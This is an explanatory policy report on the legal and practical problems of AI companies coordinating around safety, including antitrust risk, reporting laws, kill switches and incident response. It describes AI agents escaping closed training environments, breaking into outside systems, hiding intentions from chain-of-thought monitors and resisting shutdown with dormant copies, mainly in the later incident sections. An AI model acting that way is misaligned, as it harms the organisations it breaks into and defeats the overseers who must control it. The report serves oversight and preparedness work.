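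Companies can normally warn each other about an attack without breaking antitrust law. If one bank tells another which server is sending out malicious software, the two can still compete on everything they sell. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, announced that it should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Companies still have to be careful about what else they discuss, and executives who talk about next year's prices are taking a real risk. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the Justice Department has argued that exchanging information can break the law even without an agreement to fix prices.

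A joint delay carries much more legal risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that an agreement between AI developers to stop building or releasing models looks like a limit on output. Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

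The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses several versions of a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Type of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs separately with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Uncertain, but easier to defend |
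| The companies formally agree to pause | High |

A company takes the least legal risk by pausing on its own, but this is also the weakest kind of pause because the company may lose its lead. Checks on rivals and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

An official's presence doesn't make an agreement between competitors lawful. In the 1930s oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that such informal approval gave them no immunity. So if six AI companies agreed to hold back their next models for 90 days at the White House's request, the request alone would not protect them. A legal order would, because a company that obeys a binding rule isn't conspiring with its competitors. The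 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which lasted 18 days according to Just Security, were such an order.

### A lawsuit within a week

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

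The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to prove that the four companies agreed to do something, which may be hard if the main evidence is an essay and some friendly replies. Even a weak case can be expensive to fight, though, and antitrust law triples the damages if the plaintiffs win. If a joint slowdown made a service worth $5 a month less to 10 million subscribers for three months, the subscribers would lose $150 million and the companies would owe $450 million.

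Lawyers' caution also affects conversations that are much easier to defend. Chinese developers have trained models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Each American company sees only some of the suspicious accounts, so sharing information would help. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that its members had been "fairly conservative" even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it, Just Security reports. Comparing lists of suspicious accounts is much like sharing the address of a malicious server, so the caution about discussing identification seems exaggerated. Agreeing to restrict customers' access to new models would be closer to an agreement to limit output.

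Companies can ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a plan in advance, but the answer often takes months. In March 2020, however, the agencies promised to answer requests about Covid-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In late 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which companies had relied on.

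### Should AI companies get an exemption?

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work, according to an earlier version of Huamani's report. Both can be right, because much safety work involves no agreement to slow down. Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves AI companies more room to cooperate than the argument over a waiver suggests, as he writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

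The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety rules while seeking permission to limit development together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a way for the leading companies to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Their suspicion is reasonable, since a pause that protects the public from a dangerous model could also shield the leading companies from cheaper rival models. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies.

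Guidance wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one in September. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would go further. It would let companies share information about listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or models that people can't shut down. Companies could also agree to delay a model if they first told the Justice Department in writing which danger they were addressing and how far the restriction went. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address that danger.

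The companies would have to give notice but would not have to wait for approval, so they could act on the night of an incident. But the notice would be secret, so customers and smaller competitors might not learn why a product was late, and would depend on the Justice Department to spot an abuse. The Just Security article argues that the safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but its authors helped develop the proposal. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

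### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

There is already one way for the government to give rivals a defence against antitrust claims. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, allows voluntary agreements between companies that serve national defence. The process has four main steps:

1. The president, or an official acting for the president, finds that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
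2. The agency sponsoring the agreement consults the companies and works out the terms with them.
3. The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division consults the FTC and decides whether to approve it. Approval requires a finding that a less anticompetitive agreement, or none at all, could not reasonably achieve the purpose, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains.
4. The companies keep records of what they do under the agreement and show them to the government on request.

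The original law let the president give companies sweeping immunity. In 1975 Congress replaced that immunity with a defence that companies can raise if they are sued, according to the Congressional Research Service. Companies therefore have to stay within the agreement to rely on it.

The government used section 708 during the pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under a voluntary agreement. The agreement took effect in August 2020, five months after the president declared a national emergency. The Energy Department has since used section 708 to bring nuclear fuel companies together, and the Justice Department approved an updated version of their agreement in April 2026.

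Section 708 could suit an AI incident that threatens national defence, but it is slow unless the agency has drafted the agreement beforehand. Its title refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", which fits companies that want to make more masks or reactor fuel better than companies that want to release fewer models. A plan to contain a dangerous model might count as preparedness, but a general slowdown would be harder to justify. The companies also can't start the process themselves, so they would need to persuade an administration that has accused them of trying to shut out competitors.

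### A law with six days left

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 turned the agencies' reassurance about cyber warnings into law. A company that follows the Act's conditions can share technical signs of an attack, and methods of defending against one, with the government or another company, including through an ISAC. The Act protects it from antitrust claims and some other lawsuits for doing so. The government can't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act, and the company keeps its right to withhold confidential legal advice, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

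A phone company can lawfully send a competitor the address of a server that hackers are using, but it can still be sued for leaving its own network open to those hackers.

Congress gave the law an expiry date and has struggled to renew it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expires |
| 12 November 2025 | President Trump signs a bill reviving it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After a second, brief lapse, he signs an extension to 30 September |
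| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moves the expiry date to 11 December |

On 5 December 2026 the law was six days from expiring. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

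Sharing a warning will still be legal if the law lapses again, but companies will lose a clear defence, and some may share less or spend longer checking with their lawyers. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials and industry worried about this during the first lapse. The February extension applied retroactively to 30 September 2025, but a company deciding whether to send a warning during the lapse couldn't have counted on it.

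The law also covers many AI incidents poorly. If hackers steal a model, it covers the technical signs of the break-in. But if a developer finds that its own model hides its actions from testers, a warning to rivals may contain no sign of a cyberattack. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office says AI threats have "no equivalent protection". Such a warning is probably still lawful if it leaves out prices and release plans, but the company has less assurance of this.

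### When a meeting becomes a committee

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 deals with a different worry, that officials might take advice from a private group without the public knowing. When the government sets up or uses a group with outside members to get the group's collective advice, it normally has to announce the meetings, open them to the public and keep minutes. The usual notice period is 15 days, which is too long to wait during a cyberattack.

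Most emergency meetings don't trigger these duties. Officials can brief executives, ask them for facts or hear their individual opinions without triggering them. The April 2026 warning to bank chiefs about Mythos seems to have been this kind of meeting. The duties do apply if officials ask the same executives to meet regularly and agree on recommendations.

Courts have also read the law narrowly. Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force met industry executives in 2001, and campaign groups sued to see its records, arguing that the executives had been so involved that they were effectively members. In 2005 an appeals court ruled that outsiders don't count as members unless they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions.

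Groups that meet regularly need a more reliable exemption from the 1972 law, and for 19 years they had one. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) records that the department created the council in March 2006 and exempted it from the law. Power companies, banks and other operators could use it to discuss weaknesses with officials in private, since publicly discussing which substations are easiest to attack could help attackers.

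The department ended the council in March 2025 as part of wider cuts to advisory bodies. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* lists the department's AI Safety and Security Board alongside the council. Cybersecurity Dive reports that many meetings between agencies and infrastructure operators stopped. Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) describes experts' fears that intelligence sharing would suffer. Officials could still phone a company about an attack, so the loss mattered most for planning and follow-up.

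The department announced ANCHOR-CI, which replaces the old council, in a notice due for publication on 1 July 2026. CISA manages it and appoints the members. It has four kinds of council, covering individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. According to CyberScoop, it also handles the exemption from public-meeting rules differently from the old council. There had been no such body for about 15 months, while the Salt Typhoon clean-up was still going on.

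Section 708 has its own exemption from the advisory committee rules, which covers both the consultations that lead to an agreement and approved work under that agreement, as stated in the Code of Federal Regulations. This exemption makes Section 708 useful for a group of companies that expects to keep meeting in private.

### When persuasion becomes coercion

Officials can criticise companies, ask them for help and tell them what the law requires, but the First Amendment bars them from using threats to make a company punish or suppress somebody's speech.

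The clearest recent example is *NRA v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. According to the National Rifle Association, Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance companies in New York, met executives from the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 and suggested that she would go easier on unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled that, if true, this was unlawful coercion, because she had used her power over insurers to punish the association for its views. She could lawfully urge insurers to cut ties with gun groups and enforce insurance law against them, but she couldn't offer leniency in exchange for cutting those ties. An appeals court later ended the case against her because the law hadn't been clear enough in 2018 to make her personally liable.

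Courts decide whether an official coerced a company by looking at the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat and whether the official mentioned consequences. In a private meeting with a regulator, all four factors can point to coercion.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, also from 2024, involved federal officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court threw out the case without deciding whether the officials had gone too far, because the people suing hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible for the removal of their posts. Some platforms had begun restricting similar posts before the officials contacted them. The same difficulty in proving cause makes it hard to credit a White House meeting with a company's promise.

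Neither case does much to restrict a meeting about software flaws. When Henry Paulson prepared to threaten bankers with their regulator's powers in 2008, nobody's speech was at stake. A threat to close social networks during a riot, which British ministers considered in 2011, would be far riskier for American officials. Meetings with AI companies fall between these examples, because an official might ask a developer at one meeting to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks and at the next to change how it answers political questions.

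Officials may also have other powers to pressure a company. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first, as Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* explains. Warning a company that the government will use such a power for its proper purpose isn't automatically unlawful, but using it to punish a company for criticising the government would be a serious First Amendment problem.

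### Can anyone enforce a public promise?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which is mostly accurate, because a contract normally requires each side to give something and the government gave the six companies nothing definite. Microsoft's White House Offer did lead to contracts, but only when agencies bought the software.

A broken promise can still be illegal if it deceives somebody. The FTC can act against a company that misleads consumers about something likely to affect their choices. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of breaking that order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC could seek that penalty because Facebook was already under an order; it usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this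 kind.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. The SEC sued SolarWinds in 2023 over its statements about security before and after the Russian attack. A judge threw out most of the case the next year, including claims about general boasts in press releases and blog posts. But he let the SEC pursue its claim about a detailed statement on the company's website about practices such as password rules and access controls. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so the claim never reached trial.

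It is harder to hold a company liable for a broken promise than for a false statement about the present. A company that honestly intends to hire an auditor and later changes its mind may not have lied. If it says it has hired one when it hasn't, it has made a false statement that a regulator can check. Even then, the FTC would need to show that the claim mattered to customers, and investors would need to show that it mattered to the value of their shares.

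Vague wording therefore protects a company in court as well as in public, since a judge can't easily call it false. The Accord's "robust internal controls" and the December commitment to "aim" for a board review would both be hard to use in a lawsuit. Ferguson's FTC would have a better case against a company that published a specific safety procedure and didn't follow it. But that risk could discourage companies from publishing much detail.

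## What would a serious AI incident require, and what can a meeting supply?

Companies can take weeks to decide what to publish about their safety procedures, but during an incident they may have only minutes to decide what to do. Staff who would never attend a White House meeting make most of the early decisions.

The following example is invented. At 9 a.m. on a Wednesday, an AI developer discovers that one of its models has been breaking into other organisations' computers since 9 a.m. on Monday. The model should have been doing a test in a closed environment. It has broken into about one new organisation an hour, 48 so far, and copied files from some of them. It hasn't hurt anyone. Nobody knows why it did this, and at least two rivals train their models similarly, so theirs may have the same weakness.

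| Task | How fast | Who can do it | A meeting of executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Minutes | The developer, sometimes a victim or outside researcher | Comes too late |
| Stop | Seconds or minutes | The developer's staff on duty | Gets in the way if staff wait for it |
| Tell the government | The same day | The developer | Comes too late |
| Warn victims | Hours | The developer | Comes too late |
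| Warn rivals | Hours | The developer's technical staff | Helps if a rival is slow to act |
| Preserve evidence | Before anyone resets a machine | The developer, victims and rivals | Mostly comes too late |
| Inform the public | A day or two | The developer and officials | Can help or cause delay |
| Decide when to restart | Days or weeks | Executives, or officials with legal powers | Helps most |

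These speeds are judgements about this example. If the model had reached a hospital's equipment, every warning would be more urgent.

### Noticing within minutes

Most of the damage happened in the two days before anyone noticed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes faster procedures that OpenAI announced in August. Its monitoring tools are to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the tools had recognised the first break-in, a developer following these rules would have stopped the model by about 10 a.m. on Monday, after it had broken into one or two organisations instead of 48.

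OpenAI's tools worked faster than that in a real incident on 20 September. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, reached the public internet from a closed training environment. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot.

Monitoring has weaknesses, though. The tools rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and Fortune cites research showing that this text doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in that text. Monitoring also adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new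 AI safety monitoring*, so developers can save money by monitoring less.

Sometimes it takes much longer to understand what an agent did. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in late September OpenAI was still reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

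Executives can't detect a break-in by meeting, but they could agree beforehand on a limit for how long a model may act before someone notices. The companies that signed the Accord promised to monitor their models but set no such limit.

### Stopping the model without asking permission

In the September incident, an OpenAI employee acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

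In the invented example, a delay of two and a half hours on Wednesday would let the model into two or three more organisations. If staff waited for a White House meeting at 3 p.m. on Thursday, the model would get into about 30 more. Someone on duty needs permission to stop an expensive training run without first finding an executive.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping its research models. In OpenAI's *Control Room*, the company gives a limit of 35 seconds between a decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

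1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores permissions, and OpenAI hopes to remove that delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again. This is safer, but one fault could halt a great deal of research, which will tempt managers to ask for exceptions. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI also now trains these models offline,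 and a job stops automatically if monitoring shows that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A stop button of this kind works only on computers that the developer controls, so it can't remove a program that the model has left on someone else's machine. Unlike the hedge fund of 1998 or a grounded airliner, a model can be copied, and the developer may have no way to switch off a copy running elsewhere. Stan describes experts' doubts about kill switches even for models that nobody has stolen. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to survive the loss of any one part, and a company may not control all of them.

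### A reporting law that might not apply

Once the model has stopped, the developer has to work out which governments to tell.

| Law | Deadline for reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |

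The EU also has a voluntary code of practice with more specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third American state with a law on reporting AI incidents.

The developer in the example might have nothing to report to California. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require harm to have already happened. Two cover death or bodily injury, one after a loss of control and the other after unauthorised access to the model's weights. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer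 to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the model in the example only found a way out and used it, the law probably doesn't apply.

The 24-hour rule covers only incidents that already meet the definition, so it doesn't close this gap. A model could be inside a hospital's network, with patients in danger but not yet hurt, and the developer might still have no duty to report under SB 53.

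California's first AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the first rogue AI hacks, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after its models broke into Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

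Even a prompt report may not reach the people who need it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* provides a confidential online portal for incident reports. State officials can choose whether to forward a report to the federal government, and they must weigh the risk to trade secrets and security when they do. The law exempts the reports from public records requests. The first yearly report to the legislature on the incidents officials have reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

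The federal Super Intelligence Force has told developers to report rogue behaviour immediately. This is the most demanding deadline, but it is not legally binding. A developer can meet it with a phone call. A meeting would add little at this point, though officials could use an earlier one to agree on a single reporting form and phone number. Otherwise the people who understand the incident may lose time describing it separately to officials in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels.

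### Victims, rivals and Beijing

The 48 organisations need to know when and how the model got in and what it took. The developer can probably find most of this in its own records, so it should warn the organisations directly within hours, without waiting for officials. OpenAI warned the federal agencies involved in its summer incidents, even though no confidential information appeared to have leaked.

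Rivals need a more technical warning that covers what sort of test the model was doing and what to search for in their own records. Engineers can give it over the phone, and antitrust law mostly allows this. Contacting everyone is easier with AI than in earlier cases because so few companies build the most capable models. A host could reach the leading American ones in an hour, whereas Long-Term Capital Management had more than 75 trading partners.

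A call between chief executives could help if a rival's engineers believed a warning about an AI incident but lacked the authority to stop a costly training run. It would help much less if the executives spoke before their engineers did, because none of the executives would know what to look for.

Some of the developers who need the warning are in China. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to official statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also planned to hold talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides promised at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications.

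The channel may be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. If the model had got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected an American attack. A quick call explaining that it was an accident, with details that Chinese engineers could check, might have prevented retaliation. Officials are more likely to believe such a call from someone they already know, which is a good reason to follow the advice in the title of Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

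It is less clear that the channel would help Chinese developers fix their own models, because a useful warning describes a weakness that an American official may not want a competitor to know about. The announcements also left open what counts as an incident and how quickly either side must call. Trump didn't seem eager to go further. Rugaber and colleagues report that a few days later he said of cooperation with China, "Why would I want to do anything?"

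### Evidence when nobody knows the cause

Engineers who rush to clean up can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The developer should save the exact version of the model, its instructions, its written reasoning and the network records before anyone resets the test environment. Victims have much of the remaining evidence and may want to wipe their machines at once, so whoever warns them should ask them to copy their records first.

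The developer also has reasons not to investigate thoroughly, since the same records could help someone sue it. SB 53 offers some protection against this by barring developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to report such a danger anonymously inside the company. The protection extends to reports of violations of the law, but an employee who sees managers deleting records of a smaller incident might not qualify.

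An outside investigator would help, but the federal Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members in January 2025. California may soon have some qualified people. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions a new state law for certifying independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. Reviewing a model takes many of the same skills as investigating a break-in, although the work is different.

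Investigators might still not find the cause. After a plane crash, they can often recover a broken part or a recording of what the pilots did, but an AI model is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can read directly. The model may behave differently when engineers repeat the test, and its written explanation of what it did may be misleading. The developer may have to decide whether to restart without knowing why the model broke in.

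A meeting comes too late to save most of the evidence, but it can still help preserve records at rival companies. Companies that haven't had an incident may be routinely deleting old files, which a chief executive can stop with one instruction.

### What the public needs to hear

OpenAI disclosed the September incident five days after it happened. In the example, five days would be too long if the stolen files contained passwords or bank details, because customers of the 48 organisations could not protect themselves until they heard about it. But if the developer published the technical method on Wednesday, attackers could use it before anyone had fixed the weakness. It makes sense to announce the break-in and any advice for customers within a day or so, and to publish the method later.

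Officials and executives could use a meeting to agree on the basic facts, so that people don't hear four versions of them. But negotiating the wording could easily take longer than the public can safely wait, and might produce something like the three-sentence press release on Salt Typhoon. The developer should publish its advice to customers first and leave any joint statement for later.

### Who restarts first?

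OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 are the best guide to how a developer decides when to restart. It announced the first in August. The Next Web reports that for two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. It also paused its largest training run.

The second pause followed the incident of 20 September and covered all training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that before the pause could end, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI said it would never resume training the model involved.

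These were real costs, and the conditions were more specific than most promises from emergency meetings. But OpenAI wrote the conditions and could decide for itself when it had met them.

The company also has a rule for more dangerous models in its Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified" suitable safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). A company can specify safeguards well before they work. The policy is also voluntary. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under that law, but OpenAI has written a separate document for that purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so a regulator might not be able to enforce the promise to halt.

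Competition makes a pause harder, because a developer that stops alone may lose its lead. This hold-out problem may be harder to solve than the one in 1998. Every bank in the room then expected to lose money if the rescue failed, but an AI developer may think its own models don't have the weakness. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders had no easy way to check.

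A meeting of executives would be most useful at this point in the example, because there is time to hold one, few companies need to attend, and the decision belongs to the people at the top. An official could ask each company to run an agreed test for the weakness, search a month of its own records for similar break-ins, and report both results by Friday evening. Each company would then decide separately whether to pause, which carries less antitrust risk than a joint agreement. A company that found the weakness would find it hard to explain to the official why it was carrying on.

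However, the host would have to want this. Condon reports that in September, as OpenAI was pausing, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China. A president who sees a pause mainly as helping a rival country may prefer a meeting that ends with everyone resuming work.

### Plans for something worse

Most published proposals deal with loss of control, a more dangerous event than the one in the example, where the developer could stop the model once it noticed. The International AI Safety Report of 2026 defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

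*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) made an early case for planning. It examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model, and a public model helping someone make biological weapons. It drew on counterterrorism and pandemic planning, in which officials also prepare for events whose timing they can't predict.

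More detailed plans followed in 2025, several of which Gruetzemacher reviews in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Somani and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, wanted companies and governments to coordinate their emergency response in advance. Another RAND team, led by Boudreaux, set out the institutions governments would need. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety group Apollo Research, sorts incidents by how severe and lasting they are. It also proposes limits on where companies use a powerful model, which tools it has and what it may do without permission. In the example, these limits would probably have helped most, because a model with less access can do less damage before anyone notices.

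Gruetzemacher's plan depends on whether an AI system is deliberately resisting control. If it isn't, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that people prepare in advance and can quickly reset, like the trading pauses American exchanges adopted in 2010. If the system is resisting, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, because it may adapt to each one.

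| Severity | If control fails by accident | If the system resists |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Automatic kill switches, closed environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation, other AI systems to counter it |
| Middle | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks, emergency limits on computing | Shutting down networks, denying it computers, an international response |
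| Highest | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

After containing a resisting system, responders would have to remove the threat before switching anything back on. The system may have left dormant copies of itself on other computers, and these could restart the crisis.

The plan's main difficulty is that responders have to choose between the two columns, but may not know on the first day whether the system is resisting or has merely malfunctioned. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification mostly outside the plan. The lowest measures have small enough drawbacks to use despite this uncertainty, and several of them suit both kinds of incident. A mistake at the highest level could kill many people. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a loss of power could affect life-support equipment, and wants governments to strengthen food,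 medicine and power supplies first so that a shutdown would do less harm. These preparations would be worth making for many other emergencies too, but they would take years.

Someone also needs legal authority to give the order. Stan describes two competing bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the homeland security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the switch with the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works.

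A company can act faster than a cabinet secretary, and its engineers know what they are switching off. But it may hesitate to shut down a product that earns billions of dollars, and it can't order a rival to stop. A secretary could order both shutdowns, but could also use that power to punish a company the administration dislikes, a serious worry after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. One answer is to let the secretary order a short stop immediately and require a judge's approval to extend it. In the invented example, 72 hours would be long enough to test the rivals' models.

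### Has anyone practised?

The US government has run some exercises, but mainly for a different problem. CISA held its first exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and a second that September. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses involving AI systems. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the part of CISA that organised this work, lost most of its contractors six months after the playbook was published.

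The playbook would help the developer in the example describe the break-ins to the government. It would help much less with a model that acts on its own, and it doesn't settle who decides when several companies should stop training or when they may start again. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents, a change that could also help with the reporting.

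An exercise based on the invented example could take one afternoon. The company's night staff should take part along with its chief executive, because the night staff would probably see the first alert. The organisers could time how long the staff take to get permission to stop the model, and then how long a federal official takes to find someone at each rival company who can stop that company's model.
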